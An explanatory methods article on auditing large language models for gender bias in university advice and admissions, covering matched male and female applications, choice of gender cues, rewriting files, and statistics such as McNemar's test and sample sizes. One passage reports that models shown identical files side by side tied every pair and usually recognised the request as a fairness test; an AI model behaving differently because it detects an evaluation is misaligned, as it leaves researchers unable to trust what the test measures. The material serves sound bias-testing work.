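# Gender bias in AI university advice and admissions: testing whether male and female applicants are treated alike

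## What is being tested, and where it matters

Teenagers now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, where to study, and some universities use these models to help read applications. Studies of gender bias test whether a model's response changes when the same applicant is presented as a woman or as a man. Researchers usually write two versions of one application that differ only in the gender they indicate, send both to the model and compare the responses.

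A researcher sends an AI model an application from a student named Emma, who has top marks in mathematics and physics, has volunteered at a care home and has written an essay about repairing a neighbour's tractor. The researcher then opens a new session and sends the same application with the name changed to James. If asked for course suggestions, the model might offer Emma biomedical science and James mechanical engineering. If asked to rate out of ten how good a choice a particular university would be, it might answer 8 for Emma and 9 for James. If told to act as an admissions officer, it might admit one and reject the other.

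The applicant persona is the description of the applicant given to the model. The gender cue is whatever indicates the applicant's gender. Here it is a first name, but elsewhere it may be a pronoun, a grammatical ending or a plain statement. Emma's file and James's file form a matched pair, and the gender gap is the difference between the model's outputs for the two. A gap is meaningful only if its direction is given, because a one-point gap could favour either applicant.

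### Advice and admission

In the advice task, the model answers a student who asks which courses or universities to consider. In a typical prompt, from *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a final-year undergraduate states a gender, a nationality and a financial background, and asks for three universities and programmes with a good chance of acceptance. Rating a university for a student is also part of this task, because the student is still the one who acts on the answer.

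In the admission task, the model scores, chooses, admits or rejects applicants on the university's behalf. For example, in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had models admit or reject each of 1,500 synthetic applications containing an academic record and a personal statement.

A gender gap in advice means steering applicants toward different fields or institutions because of their gender. In admissions, a gap means that someone gains or loses a place. This is often worse for the individual, since a student can ignore a chatbot's advice and ask a teacher instead. Steering is harder to detect, because a girl who never hears engineering suggested may not apply, and then she won't appear in any university's rejection figures.

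The two gaps can also point in opposite directions, because the model is judging roughly what would suit a person in one case and whether a file is good enough in the other. Stereotypes about who studies what are relevant to the advice. In admissions, the model may draw on text about universities trying to recruit more women into engineering, or on training meant to stop it from discriminating. Suppose a model suggests engineering to 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men with identical files, and everyone follows the advice. A model at the admissions office then admits 60% of the women who apply and 50% of the men. The course ends up with 12 women and 20 men, but anyone who tested only the admissions model would conclude that women had the advantage.

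### How an answer comes to depend on gender

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next piece, then picks one and adds it to the text. The choice is usually partly random, so the same application can get "admit" on one run and "reject" on the next. Always picking the most probable piece removes most of this variation, though rounding differences can still change the choice when two pieces are almost equally probable.

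Suppose a model gives "admit" a 60% probability for both Emma and James, so that gender makes no difference. If the researcher runs each version of the application once, the two decisions will still differ 48% of the time. A matched pair with one version admitted and the other rejected is called a discordant pair, and a single one is very weak evidence of bias. Researchers need to check whether, over many pairs, the discordant ones favor one gender.

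A model can treat male and female applicants differently because the applicant's name is part of the text from which it calculates its probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict vast amounts of writing, much of it from the web, where women are mentioned more often near nursing and men near engineering. Shailya and colleagues warn that models risk reproducing and amplifying the distortions in this uncurated text. Developers then tune the model, typically by rewarding the answers that human raters or another model prefer. Tuning can weaken a stereotype, but it could also overcorrect, so that a model trained hard against disadvantaging women starts favouring them in close calls. This is a plausible explanation for gaps that favour women, but it's difficult to confirm without access to the training data or to the model before tuning.

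A university that builds its own scoring model can introduce bias in another way, because it will often train the model on scores that human readers gave in the past. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied this with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They deliberately raised men's scores and lowered women's by a chosen average amount, then trained simple statistical models on the altered scores. They derived that the gender gap in such a model equals the gap it would have shown with unaltered scores, plus the artificial advantage multiplied by a number from 0 to 1. The number is 0 if the model can't tell the male version of a file from the female one, and 1 if it always can. For these applications it was 0.91, so nearly all of the artificial advantage passed into the models. Leaving the applicant's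 gender out of the data fields didn't prevent this, because the essays, letters and résumés revealed it.

Isley and colleagues also found that even models trained on the original, uncorrupted scores favoured the female versions, by 0.67 points on a scale from 4 to 20. They suspect that women in the applicant pool tend to be stronger on something that human readers reward but the model's data leaves out, so the model uses signs of gender as a stand-in for it. When the researchers gave the models a broader set of information, including more on past academic performance, the gap almost disappeared. So a gender gap can appear even when the readers whose scores trained the model were fair.

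### The method comes from made-up job applications

Social scientists used correspondence audits before chatbots existed. In these audits, they send out applications that are identical except for some sign of the sender's group, such as a name, and count the replies. In the best-known example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements. As Isley and colleagues recount, applicants with names like Lakisha or Jamal got significantly fewer callbacks than those with names like Emily or Greg.

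Real acceptance rates alone can't show whether male and female applicants are treated alike. If a university admits 30% of its female applicants and 25% of its male ones, the women may simply have had better grades or applied to less crowded courses. An audit rules out these explanations by changing only the applicant's gender and keeping the rest of the file the same. This takes some care, because changing a first name can also change the age, class or ethnicity it suggests.

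Models are easier to audit than employers. An employer who receives the same résumé twice under two names will get suspicious, while a model in a fresh session keeps no trace of the first version. The researcher can therefore put both versions to the same judge, as often as the budget allows. Isley and colleagues write the quantity of interest as

bias = E[ h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f)) ]

where X is an application, T turns it into a male (m) or female (f) version, h is the model's score and E is the average over all applications. If James's file averages 7.0 and Emma's 7.4, the result is −0.4, and the female version scores higher. Other researchers subtract the other way round, so a bare minus sign tells a reader nothing.

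### Two meanings of "bias"

The formula measures a difference, and calling it "bias" can confuse readers. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input. They leave the question of whether the shift is unfair to be judged case by case.

A systematic shift and unfairness can each occur without the other. Suppose a model tells Emma about a scholarship for women in engineering and doesn't mention it to James. That is a systematic shift, but hardly anyone would call it unfair to tell a student about money she can apply for. Suppose instead that a model marks applicants down for years spent caring for relatives. Emma's and James's files are identical, so both lose the same number of points and the gender gap is zero. In a real applicant pool, the penalty could still fall mostly on women. A matched-pair test can't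 detect that kind of unfairness, however many times the researcher runs it. Whether a shift breaks the law depends on the country and how the model is used.

### Students who ask chatbots

Many students ask chatbots for advice about university. UCAS, the service that handles British university applications, surveyed more than 4,000 registered students in November 2025. According to UCAS's *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026), 48% of those who used AI had explored higher education options with it, or about 43% of everyone surveyed. Recommendations of universities and courses were the second most common topic, after information about subjects and courses. One girl of 16 or 17 gave this as a typical question: "Based on everything you know about me, where should I apply for university?" The question contains no gender cue, but a chatbot that stores earlier conversations may well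 have picked one up from those.

In the United States, EAB's *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026) surveyed 5,095 high school students in October and November 2025. It found that 46% used AI in their college search, up from 26% that spring, and that 62% of these users had asked for schools that would suit them. EAB sells AI marketing services to colleges, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and 72% of its respondents were female, so the results describe girls better than boys. EAB's *More than Half of Parents Use AI to Research Colleges* (2026) found that 57% of more than 2,500 parents had used AI to evaluate colleges for their children. At international schools, *How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026) reports that AI has influenced nearly a quarter of students' university decisions.

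It is less clear how much the advice affects students' choices. Only 10% of the AI users in the UCAS survey trusted AI with important decisions. Among those who had used it to explore higher education, 8% said they would be likely to drop a university after a negative answer from AI, compared with 48% after a bad open day. Yet 18% of the American students told EAB that they had already removed a school from their list because of AI results. The countries and the questions differ, but what people report having done is probably a better guide than what they expect to do. AI can also steer students by influencing which universities they consider in the first place, and about a third of the students in the American survey had discovered a school through AI that they hadn't considered before.

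### Universities that use AI to read applications

There is much less documented use of AI in admissions. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a College Board survey about the 2024–25 admissions cycle. A third of colleges used AI chatbots, but fewer than 5% used AI to review written application materials, and 16% were considering automatic scoring. These percentages are rough because the survey went to about 2,800 institutions and only 345 people responded.

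Virginia Tech is the clearest case of a university that has gone further, using AI to help score application essays. According to its *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI model score each essay on a 12-point scale. If the scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay, and people make every final admission decision. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, gives the same rules and adds that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and its scoring rubric. Press coverage can make the system sound more powerful than it is. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026), for instance, names Virginia Tech as an example.

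A gender gap in this model would affect scores indirectly, by changing which essays a second person reads. Suppose the human reader gives an essay an 8 and the AI model gives it a 6. No second person reads it. But if the same essay with a different gender cue got a 5 from the model, a second person would read it, and the score might change. Virginia Tech states that its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but the FAQs give no results by gender.

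Other universities use AI to assist the people who review applications. Gecker reports that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses AI programs to provide "data points" about essays and transcripts, while trained people evaluate every application. At Caltech, a chatbot interviews some applicants on video about their research projects, and faculty review the recordings. Stony Brook University is testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters. Summaries could also show a gender gap if the model highlighted different things about Emma and James.

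Nobody has a good count of how many colleges use AI in admissions. In September 2026, the US House Committee on Education and Workforce wrote to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, asking how widespread the practice is and how colleges make sure AI treats applicants impartially. The letter mentions reports that some schools use AI for final decisions, or are considering it, but names none. Experiments in which a model admits or rejects applicants outright go beyond what Virginia Tech, Caltech and the other universities above say they do. The College Board's figures may be out of date, because they describe an admissions cycle that ended before Virginia Tech began scoring applicants with its model. Sanchez (2026) writes in *Student Protections Haven’t Kept Up With Higher Ed’s Adoption of AI* that AI has reached almost every part of college operations, including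 admissions, and cites a report from the advocacy group Student Defense that protections for students haven't kept pace.

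## Building matched male and female applications

Changing "Emma" to "James" at the top of a form takes a second, but a real application also has an essay, reference letters and an email address, and any of them can reveal who wrote it. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Write or choose the applicant's record, and fix it.
2. Choose the gender cue.
3. Make the female, male and no-gender versions from that one record.
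4. Decide who is speaking to the model, such as the student, a parent or an admissions officer.
5. Write the request in several wordings, and use every wording with every version.
6. Send each prompt several times, always in a fresh session.
7. Shuffle the order of the requests and, if the model compares two applicants, the order of the applicants too.

### The applicant's record

Each matched pair should start from a record with no indication of gender. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a neutral résumé first and then add one demographic cue at a time. If a model wrote the female and male résumés separately, it might make one candidate slightly better qualified, and the test could not separate the effect of gender from the effect of the better résumé. They also recommend using one family of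 models to write the files and another to judge them, because a model may rate text in its own style more highly. In a strict matched pair, that bias would raise both versions' ratings about equally, so writing the résumés separately is the more serious danger.

A model will probably admit a near-perfect applicant and reject a hopeless one under any name, so a test using only such records could miss a preference that appears in close calls. It makes sense to include many borderline records and a few at either end. Yashwant and colleagues include unsuitable candidates to catch a model that promotes someone unqualified as well as one that demotes someone qualified. A test also needs many different records. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models more than 40,000 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, but used only 12 basic profiles in each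 field, which they list as a limitation.

### What each gender cue carries with it

The clearest way to signal an applicant's gender is to state it, either in a sentence such as "I am a woman" or in a form field that reads "Gender: female". This leaves no doubt and carries no hint of class or ethnicity. Rozado (2026) notes in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* that CVs in China, Japan and South Korea customarily have a gender field. In a chat, though, it is odd to state one's gender unprompted, and a student who mentions being a woman may seem to be asking for advice meant for women.

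Stating an applicant's gender outright could exaggerate a model's bias or hide it, depending on the model and the task. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, suspect that it exaggerates bias. They tried six cues on seven models, using advice and writing requests where the user's identity should make no difference. When users stated their gender, ethnicity or age in the message, the responses differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons. When a name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) conveyed the information instead, they differed in 1 of 24. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, worry that a stated label could hide a bias that a name would reveal, because developers train models to be careful about characteristics like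 race and sex, and the label might prompt a guarded answer.

A first name is the natural cue in admissions because every application has one, but it also conveys the most information besides gender. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 responses. The models preferred less stereotypically male names, but they also preferred older, more popular and whiter names. If the women in a test are called Margaret and Susan and the men Jayden and Tyler, the researcher is measuring age along with gender. Comparing Arabella with Wayne would similarly mix class with gender. Hispanic names can also suggest that someone is an immigrant, which *AgentFairBench* (2026) gives as a reason not to interpret its results for those names as effects of race.

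The remedy is to use many names for each gender and match the applicants on everything else. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares male and female names only within the same racial group, and holds education, work history and age fixed. Young and Matthews point out that a test with one name per group can't separate the effect of that name from the effect of the group. They used two names per group, the bare minimum. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 20 full names for each combination of race and gender in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) put 40 male and 40 female Indian first names on every résumé.

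Someone should also read the list of names before using it. Rozado's 220 first names, which came from ChatGPT, included Jordan, Taylor and Ashley, which both men and women use. *Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) used the ten most common names for newborn boys and girls in Italy, which may not be typical of people now leaving school. Its boys' list includes Andrea, which most English speakers would take for a woman's name.

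Pronouns rarely reveal an applicant's gender in text the applicant writes in English, since "I" has no gender. Gendered pronouns appear mostly in reference letters and staff notes, where they convey little besides gender. Pronouns that applicants add after their own names, as in "Emma Clarke (she/her)", may also suggest a generation or a political outlook, and Rozado found that adding them slightly raised a candidate's chance of being chosen. The male and female versions of an application therefore need to either both include them or both omit them.

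In a language like Italian, grammar can reveal the speaker's gender in an ordinary sentence. Benedetto and colleagues changed "studente" to "studentessa" (student) and "indeciso" to "indecisa" (undecided) and left the rest of the request unchanged. These endings don't suggest a class or ethnicity. But Italian also uses the masculine for people in general, so the model may read a masculine request as coming from a student of any gender. For the neutral version, the researchers replaced the ending with an asterisk or the letter ə. Some Italians write this way to be inclusive, so it may also suggest the writer's politics.

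The cue used to signal an applicant's gender can change the direction of the measured bias. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, stated identities and earlier conversations as cues in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced gender gaps in opposite directions, by more than chance would explain. A test with a single cue would have given the opposite direction from most cues 23% of the time. Names never went against the majority on gender, so they are probably the safest single cue. Using two cues is better, with a separate result for each, because an average could hide disagreement between them.

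### The no-gender baseline

If Emma's file scores 7.4 and James's 7.0, the model may have raised her score or lowered his. The no-gender baseline, which is the same file without a gender cue, shows which happened. If it scores 7.0, the female cue raised Emma's score, and if it scores 7.4, the male cue lowered James's.

It is hard to remove gender from an application without removing something else. A file with no name looks incomplete, and a model may react to that. When Weeber and colleagues asked models to judge who was at fault in personal disputes, adding any cue about the user lowered accuracy, by up to seven percentage points. So part of the difference in results between named and nameless files may come from having a name at all, whatever gender it suggests. Replacing the name with an applicant number keeps the file's format. Isley and colleagues used the placeholder "FIRSTNAME LASTNAME"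 and the pronoun "they".

A model may also default to a gender when the file gives none. Tonneau and colleagues asked three models to guess the race of users who had given no sign of it, and two of them answered "White" nearly every time. Something similar could happen with gender, especially for an applicant to engineering. A long file also contains indirect clues to gender. Gaebler and colleagues and Isley and colleagues both found that statistical models could still predict applicants' gender fairly well after names and pronouns were removed. The baseline therefore helps show whether the male or female version changed the result, but it can't show how the model would treat an applicant without assuming or inferring a gender.

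### Speaker, wording and repeats

A student may ask for advice directly, or a parent may ask on behalf of a daughter or son. Benedetto and colleagues tried both, along with a version that told the model, "You are a student and have to choose a degree." This last version produced the largest gaps, but it asked the model which courses it was considering as the student, rather than which courses a student should consider. That is closer to role-play than to advice, so researchers studying how chatbots treat students should keep role-play and advice prompts separate. In an admission task, the request normally comes from the university, and the gender cue is in the applicant's file.

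Testing several wordings of the instructions guards against a result that depends on one phrase. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate their instructions into a foreign language and back, which gave four variants with changes such as "educator" for "teacher". Researchers then have to run every wording on every version of every record. Vohra and Ravikiran tested two rewordings that at first seemed to reverse the racial gap, with a difference of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the applications in those runs differed between the groups. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

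Because answers vary from run to run, Weeber and colleagues collected three responses to each prompt, and Benedetto and colleagues collected ten for prompts without names. Some systems let the researcher set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Young and Matthews gave both versions of a case the same seed, which removes some of the accidental variation between them. The researcher should also send the male and female applications in mixed order. If all the female applications went out on Monday and all the male ones on Tuesday, and the provider updated the model overnight, any resulting change in the answers would look like a gender gap.

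### Rewriting a full file

The safest way to rewrite a long application is to mark it up once and produce every version from the marked copy. Isley and colleagues did this for essays, résumés and reference letters. A language model copied out each document and put a marker around every sign of the applicant's gender, listing the original word with its neutral, male and female alternatives. A program then filled in the markers to produce each version. Text outside the markers stays the same in all versions. Asking a model to rewrite the letter "for a man" would not guarantee this.

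These things have to change together:

- first names, nicknames, and the email addresses, links and social media handles that contain them
- pronouns, and titles such as Ms and Mr
- family terms for the applicant, such as daughter or father
- gendered job titles, such as waitress or chairman
- girls' and boys' schools, sports teams, scouting groups, sororities and fraternities
- direct statements, such as "as a woman"

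Other people in the file keep their gender. In the male version, the applicant's mother is still a mother, and a referee called Mrs Shah is still Mrs Shah. Subjects and hobbies also stay the same, so Isley and colleagues told the model not to mark nursing, engineering or ballet for changing. Boys who dance do apply to university, and if the model being tested reacts differently to them than to girls who dance, as it may well do, that difference should be part of what the test measures.

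Gaebler and colleagues were more cautious with real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They removed mentions of a husband or wife, or of being a mother or father, that could contradict the new identity. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, because a women's college would have revealed gender.

Missing a single gendered word can make the two versions differ in more than gender. Suppose the original applicant was a woman, and the male version of her reference reads, "James leads our physics club. She never misses a week." The model might infer that the teacher was careless, that the letter belongs to another student, or that James is transgender. Any of these inferences could change the male version's score, but the female version wouldn't prompt them because "she" is correct there.

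Errors like this don't cancel out over many files, because a leftover word always damages the version whose gender differs from the original applicant's. In the pool that Gaebler and colleagues used, 67% of applicants were women. If a researcher missed words at the same rate in every file, about two thirds of the damaged files would be male versions, and a model that marked down confusing letters would appear to favour women.

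### Achievements that don't swap

Some achievements have a direct counterpart, such as "head girl" and "head boy", but others don't. Isley and colleagues paired the Eagle Scout rank with the Girl Scout Gold Award, which is reasonable, but the Eagle Scout rank is probably better known, and a model may rate it more highly. A prize for young women in physics is harder to match because a prize for young men in physics would look strange. For phrases with no sensible equivalent, such as "her pregnancy", Isley and colleagues told the model to leave the alternative empty.

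When an application includes an achievement tied to gender, such as a prize for women in physics, the researcher can replace it with something neutral in every version, delete it from every version or drop the whole record. Replacing it with "a physics prize" keeps the file complete but makes the achievement sound bigger, because the prize now seems open to everyone. Deleting it makes the applicant weaker, though equally so in all versions. Dropping the record avoids both problems but distorts the sample, since the remaining files come from people whose achievements had less to do with their gender. Deletion is usually the best compromise. Researchers should report how many files their choice affected.

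### One applicant at a time, or two

A model can judge each file separately or choose between two. Judging them separately is closer to how Virginia Tech's model scores essays, and it lets the researcher use otherwise identical files, because the model never sees both. But small preferences may go undetected when both versions get the same round number. Rozado argues that a direct choice is more likely to reveal a preference.

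Showing a model identical files under different names side by side doesn't work, however. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with several names and allowed ties, the models rated the profiles equal every time. They also tied profiles that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were ignoring race. In a separate session, the researchers asked the models what the request was for, and they usually recognised it as a test of fairness. A forced choice needs two different files of similar strength.

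One file may be better than the other, so Rozado showed each pair of CVs twice and swapped the male and female names between them. The order of the files should also be swapped, because many models favour whichever applicant comes first. A model that always picked the first file would choose Emma 100 times out of 100 if she always came first, but 50 times if she came first in half the prompts. With two ways of assigning the names and two orders, each pair of files needs four prompts.

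Labels can cause the same problem. In one experiment, Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman. Several models slightly preferred A, so men seemed to have an advantage in files that no longer showed anyone's gender. When Rozado alternated the labels between men and women, the models chose both equally often.

### Nonbinary and transgender applicants

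A test that uses only male and female versions can't show how a model treats other applicants. If a model gave the female and male versions 7.5 each and a nonbinary version 6.8, the test would miss the difference. Such a gap is plausible, since Weeber and colleagues found that nonbinary users got different results from men, women or both in six of eight tasks, most clearly when the users stated their gender. A university should include nonbinary personas if its form lets applicants identify that way, or if it intends to claim that its model is fair to all applicants.

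The no-gender baseline can't stand in for nonbinary applicants, because leaving gender out is different from stating that one is nonbinary. Unisex names don't show that an applicant is nonbinary either, which is why Weeber and colleagues relabelled their name-only personas "unisex". *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) did use names such as Riley, Jordan and Quinn for nonbinary people, because it found no established list of names that also covered race. Stating the gender is clearer, with "they" in the reference letter if the applicant uses it.

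Testing whether a model treats transgender applicants differently requires a separate comparison. If a trans woman's file contains only her current name and "she", nothing in it distinguishes her from other women, so the female version already covers her. The researcher has to include something that reveals she is transgender, for instance by writing "I am a transgender woman" in one statement and "I am a woman" in an otherwise identical one. An old name on a school transcript would be more realistic, but a model might process it as a clerical error.

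### A worked application

Emma, with her top marks in physics and her tractor, can serve as an example. Her invented record contains her grades, an application for mechanical engineering, volunteering at a care home, a weekend job in a café, a leading role at school, a short statement and a reference. These parts change:

| Part of the file | Female version | Male version | No-gender version |
|---|---|---|---|
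| Name | Emma Clarke | James Clarke | Applicant 4172 |
| Email name | emma.clarke | james.clarke | applicant4172 |
| Weekend job | Waitress | Waiter | Café server |
| School role | Head girl | Head boy | Head pupil |
| Statement | "I am a mechanic's daughter." | "I am a mechanic's son." | "I am a mechanic's child." |
| Reference | "Miss Clarke mended her neighbour's tractor. Her grandmother lent her the tools." | "Mr Clarke mended his neighbour's tractor. His grandmother lent him the tools." | "Applicant 4172 mended their neighbour's tractor. Their grandmother lent them the tools." |

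The grades, the course and the care home are the same in all three, and the grandmother stays a grandmother.

Emma and James are only one pair of names, so the researcher makes 30 files using ten female names, ten male names and ten applicant numbers. Sending each file five times with each of four wordings of "Decide whether to admit this applicant" takes 600 requests, which the researcher shuffles before sending. All 600 use the same applicant record, so the next step is to add more records. For the advice task, the student would describe the same grades and interests in a message and ask which courses to consider, and the message would omit the reference.

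Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to "make this application male". The chatbot changes "head girl" to "prefect", which is a lesser post, and the teacher's "capable student" to "gifted student". It leaves the last line of the reference as "I would trust her with any engine." The first change probably hurts James, the second probably helps him, and the leftover "her" could do either.

A reviewer can start by listing every difference between the two files. Each difference should be a pair of gendered words, so mismatches such as "head girl" against "prefect" or "capable" against "gifted" will stand out. This list won't include a stray "her" in the male version, because the word is the same in both files. To find it, the reviewer has to search the male version for female words and check whom each one refers to, since some, such as "grandmother", may belong there. Isley and colleagues automated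 both kinds of check. A program confirmed that replacing the markers with the original words reproduced the source document, and a second model looked for gender cues that the first had missed. People then resolved the few files that still failed.

Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to state each applicant's gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended gender more than 90% of the time. This is a good way to check whether a cue works. It would probably not catch the faulty reference, because James's name, his title and every other pronoun still indicate a man.

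## Calculating the gap and telling it from chance

The right way to measure a gender gap depends on whether the model gave a score, made a decision or chose between two people. The formulas below subtract the male result from the female one, so a positive gap means the female version did better.

For scores, such as ratings of a university or an application, the usual measure is the mean paired difference:

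mean difference = (1/n) × Σ (Fᵢ − Mᵢ)

where n is the number of pairs, and Fᵢ and Mᵢ are the scores of the female and male versions of application i.

For decisions to admit or reject, it is the difference in admission rate:

rate difference = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of pairs in which the model admits only the female version, and c is the number in which it admits only the male version. If b is 60 and c is 40 in 1,000 pairs, the female admission rate is 2 percentage points higher. Pairs with the same decision for both versions add nothing to the gap. This measure also works for yes-or-no questions about advice, such as whether the model suggested engineering. A list of recommended courses needs converting to a number first, such as the share in science and engineering.

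When the model must choose between two applicants, the measure is the share of choices won by women:

share = W / N

where W is the number of choices women win out of N, and 50% means no preference. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of how the order of options affects models' choices, GPT-4o-mini picked the woman 54.8% of the time. It also picked whichever candidate was in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, so the order mattered far more than gender.

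A forced choice can reveal preferences too weak to change any admission decision, so a 54.8% share is not the same as a 4.8-point gap in admission rates.

### Chance variation in scores

Suppose the female versions average 0.2 points higher over 100 pairs. Another 100 applicants would give a slightly different number, and the standard error estimates how much it would typically vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for comparing two models on the same questions, and they work equally well for two versions of the same applicants:

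standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, a measure of how widely they spread. If s is 0.74, the standard error is 0.074. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the average gives a 95% confidence interval, here 0.05 to 0.35. If researchers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. This one excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

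It's important to subtract within each pair first, because this removes the large differences between applicants. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 and a researcher treated the male and female versions as two unrelated groups, the standard error would be 0.21. The interval would then run from about −0.2 to 0.6, and the same data would look like chance.

### McNemar's test

For admission decisions, the standard tool is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs. If gender makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The test asks how surprising the actual split would be:

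z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if gender made no difference.

Arcuschin and colleagues report a result for Gemini 2.5 Flash that shows how the test works. Over 1,290 pairs of university applications, the model admitted the female versions 4.3 percentage points more often, with p = 0.000119. They don't print b and c, but both can be back-calculated approximately:

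1. A gap of 4.3 points in 1,290 pairs means that b − c is about 55.5.
2. A p-value of 0.000119 corresponds to a z of about 3.85.
3. Dividing 55.5 by 3.85 and squaring the result gives about 208 discordant pairs.
4. For the difference to be about 55.5, roughly 132 must favour the female version and 76 the male.

The true counts could be a few pairs higher or lower, because the published gap is rounded and McNemar's test has several versions. But a discordant rate of about 16% is plausible, since Arcuschin and colleagues give a range of 5 to 20% for their experiments. If there were no real preference, the 208 discordant pairs would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 132 to 76 would occur about once in 8,400 tests.

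The confidence interval for a rate difference uses the same counts:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the Gemini result, this gives an interval of about 2.2 to 6.5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues publish a wider one, from 1.0 to 7.6, because the Agresti–Caffo method they use treats the two versions as separate groups of people. This is probably also why 17 of the 52 biases they report have intervals that include zero, even though all 52 passed McNemar's test.

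The version of the test matters when there are few discordant pairs. If nine of 11 favour women, the exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, gives p = 0.065. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from that figure and gives 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version was so conservative that it often missed real differences, while the mid-p version's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%. They recommend mid-p, or the simple formula above if a false-alarm rate slightly over 5% is acceptable.

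A model that favours men and women about equally often doesn't necessarily ignore names. The hiring audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 48,048 male-female pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. For GPT-5.4-mini the counts were 1,738 and 1,684, a difference easily explained by chance. But GPT-5.4-mini had more pairs in which only one applicant advanced, 3,422 against 2,577. Some of its decisions may have depended on particular names in ways that cancelled out between men and women. Comparing pairs of two male names would show how often changing the name alters the decision when gender stays the same.

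### How many applications a test needs

Before starting, a researcher should decide what size of gap would matter and calculate how many applications it takes to detect it. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the gap is real, 80 out of 100 such tests would find it significant. For scores, the number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / g²

where g is the smallest gap worth detecting, 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and 0.84 sets the power.

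The value of s has to come from a small trial run or an earlier study. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models scored Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10 under male and female names. The female versions averaged 0.162 points higher, which was 0.219 standard deviations of the paired differences, so s was 0.162 / 0.219 = 0.74 points.

With that s, detecting a gap of 0.1 points requires 7.85 × 0.548 / 0.01, or about 430 independent pairs. A gap of 0.2 points requires about 108, and one of 0.05 requires about 1,720, because halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed. University applications may give a different s, so 430 is an initial estimate.

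Testing for a gap in yes-or-no decisions usually takes more applications than testing for one in scores, because each decision carries less information. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest gaps McNemar's test could detect with 80% power if the male and female versions received different decisions in a fifth of pairs. With 200 pairs it was 8.9 percentage points, and with 1,600 pairs it was 3.1. A university that tested 200 pairs and found no significant gap could easily have missed one of 4 points.

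### Repeated runs are not new applicants

In the worked application in the previous section, a researcher sent 600 requests about one record, Emma's. The answers can give a precise estimate of the gender gap for that record, but they give almost no evidence of whether the model would show the same gap for a history applicant with average grades, however many more requests the researcher sends about Emma's record.

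Miller separates the two sources of variation. Adapted to male and female versions, his sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_F²/K + σ_M²/K) / g²

where ω² is how much the true gap varies between applicants, σ_F² and σ_M² are the run-to-run variation for each version, and K is the number of runs per version. More runs shrink only the terms divided by K. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, even unlimited runs would only bring it down to about 6.6.

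Suppose a researcher needs 430 pairs but writes only 43 applications and runs each pair ten times. If the true gap varies between applicants with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the rest of the 0.74 is run-to-run variation, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect would be about 0.26 points, compared with 0.1 for 430 separate applicants.

The simplest solution is to average all the runs, names and wordings for each applicant. This leaves one difference per applicant, and the standard error is calculated from those differences. Researchers can also use a cluster bootstrap. They draw applicants at random, with repeats allowed, keep all of each applicant's answers and recalculate the gap. They repeat this a couple of thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* resampled job postings this way because each posting supplied several pairs.

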